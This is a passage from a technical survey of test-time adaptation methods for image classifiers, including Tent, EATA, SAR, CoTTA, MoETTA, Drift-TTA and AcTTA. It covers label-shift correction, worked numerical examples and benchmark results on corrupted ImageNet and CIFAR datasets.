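ADAPT estimates the means and the covariance without labels. It stores up to 16 images per class, those that CLIP classifies most confidently. The mean for each class is 90% the average of its stored images and 10% its text features. For the final prediction, ADAPT combines the Gaussian score with CLIP's original probability and with votes from similar stored images, much as LAME does.

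The table shows CLIP's average accuracy in percent. "One at a time" means that ADAPT sees only the current and earlier images.

| Test images | CLIP unchanged | ADAPT, one at a time | ADAPT, whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and four natural shifts | 59.1 | 66.5 | 67.1 |
| ImageNet-C | 25.5 | 28.6 | 30.3 |
| Ten specialised datasets | 63.5 | 70.8 | 72.4 |

ADAPT's main results use class descriptions written by a GPT model. With CLIP's plain template instead, it scored 64.7% on the natural shifts and 67.4% on the specialised datasets, so the descriptions account for about a quarter of the gain on the natural shifts and nearly half on the specialised datasets.

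The store of confident images is essential. Without it, estimating the covariance from the stream lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C to 9.6%, far below unchanged CLIP. The order of the images matters less. Accuracy on the natural shifts was 65.4% when the least confident images came first and 66.8% when the most confident came first. Although ADAPT needs no gradient descent, it took 71 minutes to process the ImageNet test images, compared with eight for CLIP alone.

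GATE, which MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) introduced in *GATE*, limits the influence of target images on classes for which the evidence is weak. It makes two passes over the stored features of the whole target set. In the first, it selects up to 20 images per class, weighted by how strongly CLIP assigns them to the class, and fits a Gaussian to them. It fits another Gaussian to the text features of several descriptions of the class. In the second pass, it combines the two scores for each class, giving the image score a weight of

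ω = n/(n + 20) × r, but at most 0.5,

where n is the sum of the selected images' weights and r is their average. Twenty images with weights of 0.9 give n = 18 and ω = 18/38 × 0.9 = 0.43. A single such image gives ω = 0.04, so the text decides almost alone. GATE adds the combined score, within fixed limits, to CLIP's original scores for its 15 most likely classes.

GATE improved accuracy by an average of 5.4 points across seven combinations of networks and groups of datasets. On six of the datasets, the text Gaussian raised average accuracy from 61.2% to 62.6%, the image Gaussian to 64.1%, and the limit on weak evidence to 65.3%. On UCF101, a dataset of human actions, MohajerAnsari and colleagues deliberately assigned 40% of the selected images to wrong classes, and accuracy fell from 72.6% to 66.1%, barely above the 65.6% of unchanged CLIP.

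GATE is newer than ADAPT but does not seem to be more accurate. With the same CLIP network, GATE averaged 65.7% on ImageNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. ADAPT, taking one image at a time, averaged 67.0% on the same datasets, calculated from the figures Zhang and colleagues report. This is only a rough ranking, because the two methods used different text and GATE's comparison does not include ADAPT.

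### Correcting for new class proportions

ADAPT's formula assumes equally common classes. If the only change is label shift, Bayes' rule gives an exact correction for the new proportions. If s stands for source and t for target,

p_s(y|x) = p(x|y) p_s(y) / p_s(x) and p_t(y|x) = p(x|y) p_t(y) / p_t(x).

The term p(x|y) is the same in both, so dividing one equation by the other removes it:

p_t(y|x) = p_s(y|x) × p_t(y)/p_s(y) × p_s(x)/p_t(x).

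The last factor is the same for every class. Saerens and colleagues therefore proposed in 2002 multiplying each class's probability by its new proportion divided by its old one, then rescaling the results to add up to one.

Suppose a network gives a patient a probability of 0.6 for a cold and 0.4 for flu. The two were equally common in the source data, but now 10% of patients have a cold and 90% have flu. The rule gives 0.6 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.12 for a cold and 0.4 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.72 for flu. These add up to 0.84, so the corrected probabilities are 0.12/0.84 ≈ 0.14 and 0.72/0.84 ≈ 0.86. The prediction changes from a cold to flu, although the patient's symptoms haven't changed.

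Like NEO, this rule changes only the offsets of the last layer. Multiplying each class's probability by p_t(y)/p_s(y) and rescaling is the same as adding the logarithm of that ratio to the class's score before the softmax.

### Estimating the new proportions

A clinic may know the new proportions from its laboratory tests. Otherwise it has to estimate them from the network's predictions, and simply counting the predictions gives the wrong answer. Suppose the network is right for 90% of patients with flu and 90% of patients with a cold, and it now predicts flu for 75% of patients. If q is the true share with flu, the predictions for flu consist of 90% of that share and 10% of the rest:

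0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.75, so q = 0.81.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend this calculation to any number of classes. They use held-out labelled source data to measure the network's confusion matrix, which gives the share of each true class that the network assigns to each predicted class. These shares stay the same under label shift, so they can find the new class proportions by solving a set of linear equations. Lipton and colleagues then retrain the classifier with weighted examples, but the rule of Saerens and colleagues can use the same estimates without retraining.

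The method needs source examples of every class that occurs in the target data. The network can be biased or badly calibrated, but it must be able to tell the classes apart. If it were right for only 55% of each group, the share of flu predictions would be 0.55q + 0.45(1 − q), and an error of one point in that share would become ten points in q. With the better network, it would become 1.25 points. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022), which repeats the estimate as the proportions change over time, warns that inverting the matrix can amplify small errors.

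Saerens and colleagues estimated the proportions by *expectation maximisation*, which uses the probabilities instead of only the predicted classes. It starts with the old proportions, corrects every input's probabilities for them, and takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new proportions. It then repeats both steps with the new proportions. If the clinic's network always gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9, the average probability of flu is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Correcting for this share and averaging again gives 0.77, and further rounds approach 0.81, the same answer as before.

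This estimate relies on calibrated probabilities. If the same network gave its predicted class a probability of 0.99 but was still right 90% of the time, the estimate would settle at 0.76. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu et al., 2020) shows that, in a similar two-class case, the error is proportional to both the size of the label shift and the miscalibration, so overconfidence causes the largest errors when the shift is large and correction is most needed.

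Neural networks are often overconfident, and earlier experiments found that expectation maximisation did worse than the confusion matrix when it used their raw probabilities. It did better than the confusion matrix after the probabilities were calibrated. In experiments on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, Garg and colleagues found that its mean squared error could be between a half and a tenth of the confusion matrix's, depending on the shift. They attribute the difference to information that the confusion matrix loses by treating a prediction of 51% like one of 99%. They calibrate on held-out source data, using a form of temperature scaling that also learns one offset per class.

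### When the inputs shift as well

Both estimates fail if the inputs within a class change, because the network's errors on source data no longer match its errors on target data. Suppose half of the clinic's patients still have flu, but a new thermometer reads too high. The network still recognises 90% of flu patients, but now predicts flu for 60% of patients with a cold. It therefore predicts flu for 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 75% of all patients, as in the earlier example, so the estimated share of flu is again 81%, although the true share is 50%.

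The correction then makes the error worse. With proportions of 81% and 19%, the network predicts flu for every patient whose original probability of a cold was below 0.81, so it misclassifies even more patients with colds. Newer estimators can have the same problem. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) also assumes that the features within each class stay the same.

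One precaution is to move the estimated class proportions towards equal shares. The survey *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) describes ROID, a method that does this while adapting the network to shifted inputs. ROID averages the predicted probabilities over a batch, adds a constant γ to each class's average, and divides by 1 + γ times the number of classes. With two classes and γ = 0.5, averages of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.7 and 0.3. This limits the damage from a bad estimate but also weakens the effect of a correct one.

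NEO has the opposite difficulty, because if flu really becomes more common, it lowers the offset for flu, which the rule of Saerens and colleagues would raise. This is the same ambiguity as in Jhawar and Wang's two-class model. The clinic could use laboratory tests for a few dozen patients to find out which way to move the offset.

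## Updating a few parameters on unlabelled inputs

The corrections so far use a formula to calculate new values directly. For example, the clinic's new offset for flu comes from the estimated share of flu patients. Methods based on entropy minimisation have no such formula, so they search for good values by gradient descent. This can work better than re-estimating statistics, but it can also ruin a working network.

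### Tent

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced the method on which most later ones build. For each batch of target images, Tent takes four steps:

1. Run the images through the network, normalising each layer with the batch's own means and variances, as in statistics re-estimation.
2. Output the predictions.
3. Compute the entropy of each image's predicted probabilities and average it over the batch.
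4. Calculate how this average depends on every scale γ and offset β in the normalisation layers, and move them all a small step in the direction that lowers it.

All other weights stay frozen. The new scales and offsets take effect only from the next batch, which saves a second pass through the network.

The entropy of a prediction with probabilities p_k is

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k.

With two classes and the natural logarithm, entropy falls from 0.69 when the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, to 0.50 when they are 0.8 and 0.2, and to 0.20 when they are 0.95 and 0.05. The formula contains no label, so the network can be updated to lower its entropy without the correct answer. Wang and colleagues chose entropy because, on CIFAR-100-C, predictions with lower entropy were more often correct and heavier corruption raised the entropy.

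At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, re-estimation cut the error from 40.8% to 17.3%, and Tent cut it to 14.3%. On CIFAR-100-C, the error fell from 67.2% to 42.6% with re-estimation and to 37.3% with Tent. Most of the improvement on the CIFAR sets came from the new statistics, and the gradient steps lowered the error by another three to five points. Tent also had a lower error than re-estimation on ImageNet-C.

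### How confidence can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose a network tells dogs from cats with a single score s. The probability of "dog" is p = 1/(1 + e^−s), so a positive score means "dog". A batch contains two dogs with scores of 1 and 2 and a cat with a score of −0.5. All three predictions are correct, and their average entropy is 0.54.

Tent now adjusts one offset that it adds to every score. Raising the offset makes the network more confident about the dogs and, at first, less confident about the cat. The slope of the entropy is −s × p(1 − p), so the dogs push the offset up with strengths of 0.20 and 0.21, while the cat pushes it down with a strength of 0.12. The offset therefore rises, which brings the cat's score closer to zero and weakens its push. Once the cat's score is positive, it pushes the offset up too. At an offset of 2, the scores are 3, 4 and 1.5. The average entropy has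 fallen to 0.25, but the network classifies the cat as a dog with 82% confidence.

The same outcome is possible in a real network with thousands of scales and offsets. A network that assigns every image to one class with complete confidence has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by averaging the entropy over a batch, so that images of different classes favour different parameter changes. If the stream arrives sorted by class, however, a batch may contain only dogs, with no images of other classes to counteract the shift toward that class. Small batches have a similar problem because they contain few classes. Re-estimation also fails on such batches, but its errors disappear with the next batch, whereas Tent's errors persist in the updated parameters.

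Entropy minimisation also needs a network that is right often enough to begin with. A network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits misclassified 71.3% of the house numbers in the SVHN dataset, and Tent raised this to 79.8%. A network trained on SVHN misclassified only 18.2% of the MNIST digits, and Tent lowered this to 10.0%.

Pseudo-labelling is closely related to entropy minimisation. One copy of the network predicts a class for each image, and another copy trains on that prediction as if it were the correct label. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the second copy's probability for the label. The size of its slope is 1/p, so a label with a probability of only 0.1 has a strong influence on training, with a slope of size 10. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, instead used the loss (1 − p^q)/q, whose slope has size p^(q−1).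 With q = 0.8, the slope for the same label has size 1.6. This loss consistently beat entropy minimisation on ImageNet-sized datasets when the shift stayed the same throughout.

### Limiting bad updates

EATA, SAR and CoTTA each limit the damage from bad updates in a different way. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) later tested EATA and CoTTA on very long streams.

EATA limits the effect of unreliable images on adaptation. It is based on the finding, noted in the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), that adapting to images with high entropy can reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, EATA ignores every image whose entropy H is above 0.4 × log 1000 = 2.76 and gives the others a weight of e^(2.76 − H). An image with an entropy of 1 has a weight of 5.8, and one with an entropy of 2.5 has a weight of 1.3. EATA also skips images whose predictions resemble the average of earlier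 predictions, so that one common class cannot dominate the updates. It adds a penalty for moving parameters away from their original values, which is larger for parameters that matter more on source data. Measuring their importance requires some source images, typically 2,000. The entropy filter does not catch confident errors, because they have low entropy and so get large weights.

SAR is meant for small batches, mixed shifts and skewed classes, where a single noisy step can do great harm. It also filters by entropy, but then looks for what *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* calls a flat area of the entropy surface, where a small change in the parameters hardly changes the entropy. To find one, it moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the entropy most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the parameters from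 before that move. SAR also keeps a running average of the entropy. If this drops below 0.2, SAR restores the parameters the network had before adaptation, because the network has probably collapsed onto a few classes.

CoTTA addresses errors that build up over time. It keeps a second copy of the network, the teacher, whose weights are a slow running average of the adapted network's weights. The adapted network learns to match the teacher's predictions. When confidence is low, CoTTA averages these predictions over up to 32 altered versions of the image. At every step, it resets a random 0.1% of the weights to their values before adaptation, so about 37% of the weights have never been reset after 1,000 steps. Unlike the other methods, CoTTA updates all the weights, so it fits this section only loosely.

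### Adapting without a backward pass

Computing a gradient normally requires backpropagation, which keeps the activations of many layers in memory. FOA uses trial and error instead. It adds a few adjustable vectors to the input of a vision transformer, tries 28 versions of them on each batch, and generates the next versions around those that scored best. A version scores well if it produces low-entropy predictions and feature statistics close to those of the source data.

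Zeroth-order methods estimate the gradient from pairs of forward passes. They move the parameters θ by a small amount ε in a random direction u, then by the same amount in the opposite direction, and compare the losses:

slope along u ≈ (L(θ + εu) − L(θ − εu)) / 2ε.

If the losses are 0.52 and 0.50 and ε is 0.01, the slope is 1, so the method moves the parameters against u. One pair of losses gives the slope in only one direction, and the noise in the estimated gradient grows with the number of parameters. *Curvature-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reduces this noise with a method called CAZO. It takes larger trial steps in directions where the loss surface is flat and smaller ones where it is sharply curved, and updates only a small added component in one early layer.

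The table shows their results for ViT-Base on the most severely corrupted ImageNet-C images, with the model reset before each type of corruption. The times are for processing 50,000 images.

| Method | Accuracy | Forward passes per image | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged network | 55.5% | 1 | 1,543 MB | 93 s |
| Tent | 59.8% | 1 | 6,404 MB | 210 s |
| SAR | 62.7% | 1 or 2 | 6,405 MB | 246 s |
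| CoTTA | 61.9% | 3 or 35 | 17,773 MB | 961 s |
| EATA | 66.8% | 1 | 6,696 MB | 346 s |
| FOA | 65.8% | 28 | 1,553 MB | 2,885 s |
| ZOA (zeroth-order) | 67.5% | 2 | 1,660 MB | 398 s |
| CAZO, 2 directions | 65.2% | 4 | 1,693 MB | 417 s |
| CAZO, 20 directions | 69.0% | 40 | 1,695 MB | 3,127 s |

These methods use less memory but can take longer. With 20 directions, CAZO took about 15 times as long as Tent. CAZO's higher accuracy doesn't show that estimated gradients are better than exact ones, because CAZO and FOA also use feature statistics from clean images, which Tent doesn't use. Tent's average is also lowered by its result on fog, where it scored 2.7% and the unchanged network scored 65.7%. On the other 14 corruptions, Tent averaged 63.9%.

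### Separate parameters for mixed shifts

A model in a public service may receive noisy, foggy and clean images in the same batch. *MoETTA* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used Tent to adapt a vision transformer to each ImageNet-C corruption separately. The resulting parameter changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.69, and the changes for one corruption were almost unrelated to those for some of the others. A single set of scales and offsets for a mixed batch therefore has to be a compromise between corruptions.

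MoETTA adds several experts to nearly every layer normalisation layer. Each expert is a set of adjustments to the layer's original scales and offsets, which stay frozen. The adjustments start at zero. At each layer, a small router averages the image's activations over all patches and selects one expert. The layer then adds that expert's adjustments to the original values, so two images in one batch can receive different corrections. Entropy minimisation trains the experts and the routers, using only images whose entropy is below a moving threshold.

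The router could also send every image to the same expert. To discourage this, MoETTA adds the loss

N × Σ_i F_i P_i,

where N is the number of experts, F_i is the share of images sent to expert i, and P_i is the router's average probability for it. With two experts and an even split, the loss is 2 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1. If all images go to one expert with a probability of 0.9, it is 1.8.

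Fan and colleagues tested ViT-Base on three mixed streams. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Stream | Unchanged | Tent | EATA | SAR | MoETTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C | 55.5 | 63.2 | 64.3 | 60.8 | 67.2 |
| The same plus ImageNet-R, -Sketch and -A | 54.2 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 58.7 | 65.1 |
| The same plus clean ImageNet images | 55.9 | 62.3 | 63.2 | 60.0 | 66.2 |

MoETTA took 2.5 times as long as the unchanged network, and Tent took 2.3 times as long. The second stream draws on 750,000 corrupted photographs and about 88,000 other images, so these averages are weak evidence about natural shifts.

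Accuracy on the first stream dropped to 22.4% without the experts and to 26.3% without the balancing loss. The first figure probably exaggerates how much the experts contribute, because MoETTA uses a learning rate (the size of each gradient step) of 0.001, and plain Tent also did worse than the unchanged network at that rate.

### Learning the correction in advance

Lowering the entropy of a prediction makes it more confident whether or not it is right. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao, 2026) introduced Drift-TTA, which gets most of its correction from a source other than lowering entropy. It compares the activations after each block of a vision transformer for a clean image and a corrupted version. Across the 75 conditions of CIFAR-100-C, the distance between the two sets of activations had a correlation of 0.73 with the error.

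Drift-TTA attaches small adapters to selected layers. If a layer computes Wx + b, it now computes

Wx + b + αABx.

The matrices A and B are narrow. In ViT-Base, W can be a 768 × 768 matrix with 589,824 entries, while A and B together have 6,144. A starts at zero, so at first the adapters change nothing. Before deployment, gradient descent adjusts A and B to bring the activations and outputs for a corrupted image closer to those the original network produces for the clean image. A weaker penalty discourages changes in how the network processes clean images. This training needs no class labels, but someone has to choose the artificial corruptions.

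If there are no clean images, Drift-TTA takes an already corrupted image, corrupts it further, and learns to undo the added corruption. The adapters stay frozen during use. An online version adjusts only their strengths α (36 numbers in ViT-Base) by minimising the entropy of the current batch. It resets them to 1 before the next batch, so errors cannot build up.

The table shows accuracy in percent at the highest severity. The CIFAR-100-C results are for the online version.

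| Network and test set | Unchanged | Best rival | Drift-TTA, no clean images | Drift-TTA, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100-C | 61.6 | 75.7 (PEA) | 74.9 | 78.2 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100-C | 35.8 | 42.6 (BITTA) | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| ViT-Base, ImageNet-C | 55.5 | 66.1 (FOA) | 60.2 | 60.7 |
| CLIP, ImageNet-C | 25.7 | 31.9 (BITTA) | 31.9 | 31.5 |

Drift-TTA is clearly ahead on CIFAR-100-C but not on ImageNet-C, where SAR, CMF and PEA beat it with ViT-Base. Sabour and colleagues trained a separate set of adapters for each corruption, using the other 14, so the adapters tested on Gaussian noise had been trained on two similar kinds of noise. In a stricter test, they trained one set on all 15 corruptions and tested it on four others. On the ImageNet versions of those four, ViT-Base improved from 62.9% to 68.4%, slightly ahead of PEA's 67.6%. All results come from single runs.

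The correction can also make a model worse. Without clean images, it lowered ViT-Base's accuracy on the impulse noise in CIFAR-100-C from 54.1% to 45.3%. With clean images, it reduced the average calibration error on CIFAR-100-C from 10.1% to 8.1% but raised it on ImageNet-C from 11.5% to 13.0%.

### Collapse and resets

Press and colleagues say that a network has *collapsed* when adaptation has made it less accurate than the unchanged network. To test whether this eventually happens, they built streams of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the usual test. One corruption gradually changes into another, such as fog into rain, while the difficulty for an unchanged ResNet-50 stays about the same.

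RDumb is a deliberately simple method used as a comparison for existing ones. It uses EATA's filters and weights but not EATA's penalty, and restores the original network after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy in percent on the usual test and on the long streams of medium difficulty.

| Method | Usual test | Long streams |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged network | 18.0 | 17.3 |
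| Re-estimation | 31.5 | 27.9 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 1.4 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 7.7 |
| EATA without the penalty | 43.8 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 35.4 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 38.9 |

CoTTA and EATA without the penalty seemed safe on the shorter test, so a method that works for a few hundred thousand images may still fail later. EATA was the only earlier gradient-based method that did not collapse with ResNet-50, but with a vision transformer it scored 38.5%, compared with 42.0% for the unchanged network and 50.2% for RDumb. Plain re-estimation had a better average over all the test streams than six of the seven earlier gradient-based methods.

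*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* found the same long-term decline on ImageNet-R and DomainNet, so the decline is not limited to artificial corruptions. The paper also criticises periodic resets because accuracy drops sharply after each one and no single interval is likely to suit every stream.

More recent tests support resetting, but not necessarily at fixed intervals. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested methods on ViT-Base with images fed one at a time. RDumb reduced the error on ImageNet-C from 55.8% to 40.8%, compared with 43.8% for Tent, 46.1% for SAR, and between 42.4% and 43.0% for three methods from 2025 and 2026.

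Their own method, SEGA, resets the network only when there is a warning sign. It covers 10% and then 20% of each image and averages the two changes in entropy. If the entropy goes from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 1.1, the average change is (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3. When the running average of these changes exceeds seven times its lowest value so far, SEGA restores the original weights. It also skips the images whose entropy changes least. SEGA's error was 37.1%. Without the resets and the skipping, the error was 62.2%, worse than the unchanged network's, and the resets alone reduced it to 37.7%.

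Resets are not always necessary. M2A, a 2026 method that does not use them, had an error of 11.1% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 15.5% for RDumb and 10.8% for SEGA. But when corruptions alternated from image to image on ImageNet-C, M2A's error rose to 89.6%, while RDumb's was 41.5%.

### Choosing settings without labels

The learning rate can determine whether adaptation helps. In Fan and colleagues' tests on mixed corruptions, the unchanged network scored 55.5%. Tent scored 61.6% with a learning rate of 0.0001, 63.1% with 0.0005 and 53.6% with 0.001, so doubling the best rate turned a gain of 7.6 points into a loss of 1.9. SAR was much less sensitive and stayed between 60.4% and 60.8% as the rate increased sixfold.

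Fan and colleagues chose the learning rate for each competing method by measuring accuracy on the same kind of stream they used for testing. This makes the comparison fairer, but measuring accuracy requires labels that the owner of a deployed network does not have. Choosing the rate that gives the lowest entropy would not work, because a collapsed network also has very low entropy.

Published results for one method can therefore differ greatly. On the fog images in ImageNet-C, Zhang and colleagues report 2.7% for Tent with ViT-Base, while Sabour and colleagues report 65.2%. The unchanged network scored 65.7% in both studies, so the difference probably comes from how each group ran Tent. Rusak and colleagues warn that another method's apparent advantage over Tent came from a comparison that used Tent's default settings on a new dataset. They recommend that researchers disclose how they chose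 their settings.

Press and colleagues chose the reset interval of 1,000 batches using the four corruptions that ImageNet-C reserves for tuning. The owner of the blurry camera can similarly blur labelled source images, arrange them in a realistic order, and test several learning rates and reset intervals on a long stream. The chosen settings may still be wrong if the real shift differs from the simulated blur, so a low learning rate and frequent resets are safer.

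### When other people supply the inputs

If a network adapts to a stream from many users, one user's inputs can change the predictions for everyone else. An attacker can therefore submit inputs that distort the correction, without touching the other users' inputs. The influence ends with the batch if the statistics are re-estimated for each batch, but with Tent it stays in the scales and offsets until the next reset. Entropy filters are not a reliable defence, because a harmful input can produce a confident prediction.

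Researchers have tested defences that make the statistics harder to distort. One replaces the mean with the median. If nine values in a channel are 1 and the tenth is 21, the mean is 3 but the median is 1. Another gives more weight to the stored source statistics, which limits the influence of any one batch but also weakens the correction when the shift is real. Both can reduce an attacker's influence but not remove it. A service can also keep separate adapted parameters for each user, or compute the correction once from trusted inputs, test it, and freeze it.

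## Changing the structure of a frozen network

Tent and similar methods change numbers in a network's existing layers. An engineer can also leave every trained weight alone and change the computation around the weights: the shape of the activation function, the tokens that enter a transformer, the number of times a layer runs, or how attention is spread over its inputs. Of these changes, only the one to the activation function has results in this report on the standard corruption benchmarks. Researchers have tested the others mainly on ordinary data, where a gain is not evidence that the change corrects a shift.

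### A movable activation function

In many networks, an activation function follows each normalisation layer. A common one, ReLU, sets every value below a threshold of zero to zero, which wiped out nearly all the values in the edge channel once blur had centred them on −1. Re-estimation moves the values back to the threshold. Kim, Han and Hwang (2026), in *AcTTA*, move the threshold to the values instead. They replace the activation function φ(x) with

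g(x) = φ(x − c) + [λ₋ + (λ₊ − λ₋) σ(β(x − c))] (x − c).

Here c is the new threshold, and λ₋ and λ₊ are extra slopes for inputs well below and well above it. The sigmoid σ rises from 0 to 1 to blend the two slopes, and the constant β sets how sharply it rises. At the start, c, λ₋ and λ₊ are all zero, so the bracket is zero and φ(x − c) equals φ(x). The modified network therefore gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

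With ReLU and c = −1, an input of −0.5 produces 0.5 instead of 0. If λ₋ is also set to 0.1, an input of −3 produces about 0.1 × (−3 + 1) = −0.2, where ReLU would give 0. This small slope lets gradient descent use the values that the shift has pushed below the threshold, because ReLU passes no gradient back for negative inputs.

AcTTA learns the thresholds and slopes by gradient descent during use, with the same label-free objectives as other test-time adaptation methods, such as Tent's entropy minimisation. Each channel has its own three parameters. The table shows the error in percent at the highest severity when Kim and colleagues updated different sets of parameters with Tent's objective. WRN-28 uses batch normalisation, and ViT-B/16 (ViT-Base) uses layer normalisation.

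| Parameters updated | WRN-28, CIFAR-10-C | ViT-B/16, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 | 62.1 |
| Scales and offsets (Tent) | 18.5 | 53.9 |
| Scales, offsets, thresholds and slopes | 18.1 | 52.4 |
| Thresholds and slopes | 17.0 | 55.3 |
| Thresholds | 17.5 | 61.6 |

On WRN-28, the best setting leaves the scales and offsets unchanged. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics already lowers the error from 43.5% to 20.6%, so most of the drop has little to do with activation functions. The last two rows also used a learning rate ten times as high as the others, so the 1.5-point advantage over Tent may come partly from faster learning. AcTTA does tolerate such rates better than Tent. On CIFAR-100-C, a tenfold increase raised Tent's error from 35.3% to 51.6%, while AcTTA's error at the higher rate was 34.6%.

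On the transformer, the best setting also updates the scales and offsets. Moving the thresholds alone hardly helps, probably because layer normalisation already recentres each input. Nearly all of the extra gain comes from the slope below the threshold, λ₋. Adding only this slope to Tent's parameters also gives an error of 52.4%.

Giving a network more freedom to adapt can increase its error. When Kim and colleagues gave every position in the image its own parameters, about 3.5 million in all, WRN-28's error rose to 58.8%. The error also depends on how many layers have movable activation functions. On ViT-B/16, it was 51.4% when about a quarter of the network's depth had them and 65.8% when all of it did, which is worse than no adaptation. The best share differed between networks, and finding it requires labels. Kim and colleagues chose half.

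AcTTA seems most useful for networks that have no stored statistics to correct. For a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, Tent left the error on ImageNet-C at 69.6%, about the same as without adaptation, and AcTTA lowered it to 66.8%. Adding AcTTA to ROID, a stronger method, lowered the error from 64.4% to 55.9%. With batch normalisation, adding AcTTA to ROID raised the error slightly, from 59.2% to 59.7%.

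Kim and colleagues also tested shifts other than corruption. Adding AcTTA to Tent reduced the error on ImageNet-A from 66.1% to 59.3%, on ImageNet-R from 49.0% to 47.2%, and on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, from 16.8% to 15.1%. The paper does not give the unadapted network's error on these three sets, so the overall benefit of adaptation cannot be calculated from these results.

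Small batches remain a problem. With batches of four, AcTTA with Tent's objective had an error of 55.0% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 57.4% for Tent and 46.8% for the unchanged network. On ImageNet-C, AcTTA with Tent's objective matched the unchanged transformer's error of 62.1%, while AcTTA with five other objectives had errors between 72.7% and 87.1%. It is therefore better to leave these networks unchanged when images have to be processed in very small batches.

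On longer streams, AcTTA preserved more of the network's original accuracy than Tent did. After a network had adapted to 15 corruptions in a row, its error on clean CIFAR-100 images was 28.3% with AcTTA and 48.4% with Tent. AcTTA takes about 50% more time and memory than Tent.

### An empty token for a vision transformer

A vision transformer represents each patch of an image as a list of numbers, called a token. In every layer, attention mixes information between tokens, and an extra class token collects information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues reported in 2024 that some patch tokens in trained transformers become far larger in magnitude than the rest. These outliers mostly lie in plain background. They lose the details of their own patch, hold information about the whole image, and receive much of the class token's attention. Darcet and colleagues removed them by training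 new models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that hold this information in their place.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, get a similar effect from a finished model. They traced the outliers to a few neurons, each of which produces one activation per token. Their method has four steps:

1. Run a set of images through the model and mark the tokens whose size exceeds a threshold.
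2. Find the neurons with the highest average activation at the marked tokens, looking only at layers up to the point where the outliers appear. OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 needed ten neurons and DINOv2's ViT-L/14 needed 45.
3. Add one token to the input, filled with zeros.
4. For every new image, copy each of these neurons' highest activation into the added token and set its activation at all other tokens to zero.

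If a neuron's activations at three patches are 0.2, 9 and 0.1, all three become zero and the new token receives the largest value, 9. The outlier then forms in the new token rather than in an image patch. None of these steps needs labels or gradients. The copying is essential, because OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy dropped by about 20% when Jiang and colleagues set the neurons to zero without moving their activations.

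The table shows results on ordinary images, in percent. In object discovery, an algorithm draws a box around an object using the model's features and no labels. The score is the share of images where the box fits. The segmentation score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Task and model | Unchanged | Test-time register | Trained registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object discovery on VOC 2007, DINOv2 | 32.2 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
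| Object discovery on VOC 2007, OpenCLIP | 30.8 | 30.9 | not available |
| Segmentation on ADE20k, DINOv2 | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Classification on ImageNet, DINOv2 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 86.7 |
| Classification on ImageNet, OpenCLIP | 77.4 | 77.5 | not available |

The register helps with tasks that depend on where things are in the image, most of all object discovery in DINOv2. It leaves classification almost unchanged. In a model that answers questions about images, it made the attention maps easier to interpret but left the average score over eight benchmarks at 46.2.

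Jiang and colleagues ran one test on altered images, but it did not use a register. The dataset contains about 1,000 photographs of objects with a misleading word written on them, and the word led CLIP to the wrong answer in 50.5% of cases. The researchers located the text with character recognition software and moved the outliers onto the patches that contained it. Since outlier tokens lose their local content, this hid the word from the later layers, and it then misled CLIP in only 7.5% of cases. Painting over the text with its average colour worked about as well, at 7.6%. The result is good evidence that the neurons control where the outliers form, but the test did not cover blur, noise or a new camera.

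Registers also might not help a network that relies on the background. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) measured how often the patch whose features were most similar to the representation of the whole image lay on the object. It did so in 68.4% of images for a ResNet, 42.7% for a vision transformer, and 41.5% for a vision transformer with registers, even though the registers had removed the outliers. Shi and colleagues conclude that the outliers are a symptom. They argue that the transformer learns from the start of training to store information about the object in background patches, because an image-level label does not indicate where the object is. Their remedy changes how the model is trained, so it cannot be applied to a finished network.

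Registers can also improve a model later trained on the corrected features. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added registers to a frozen image encoder and trained an image generator on its output. The generator's FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, fell from 5.89 to 4.63. The experiment used ordinary ImageNet images, and the generator could adjust to the new features throughout its training. Adding a register to the encoder of an already trained generator could have a different effect.

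### Running some layers twice

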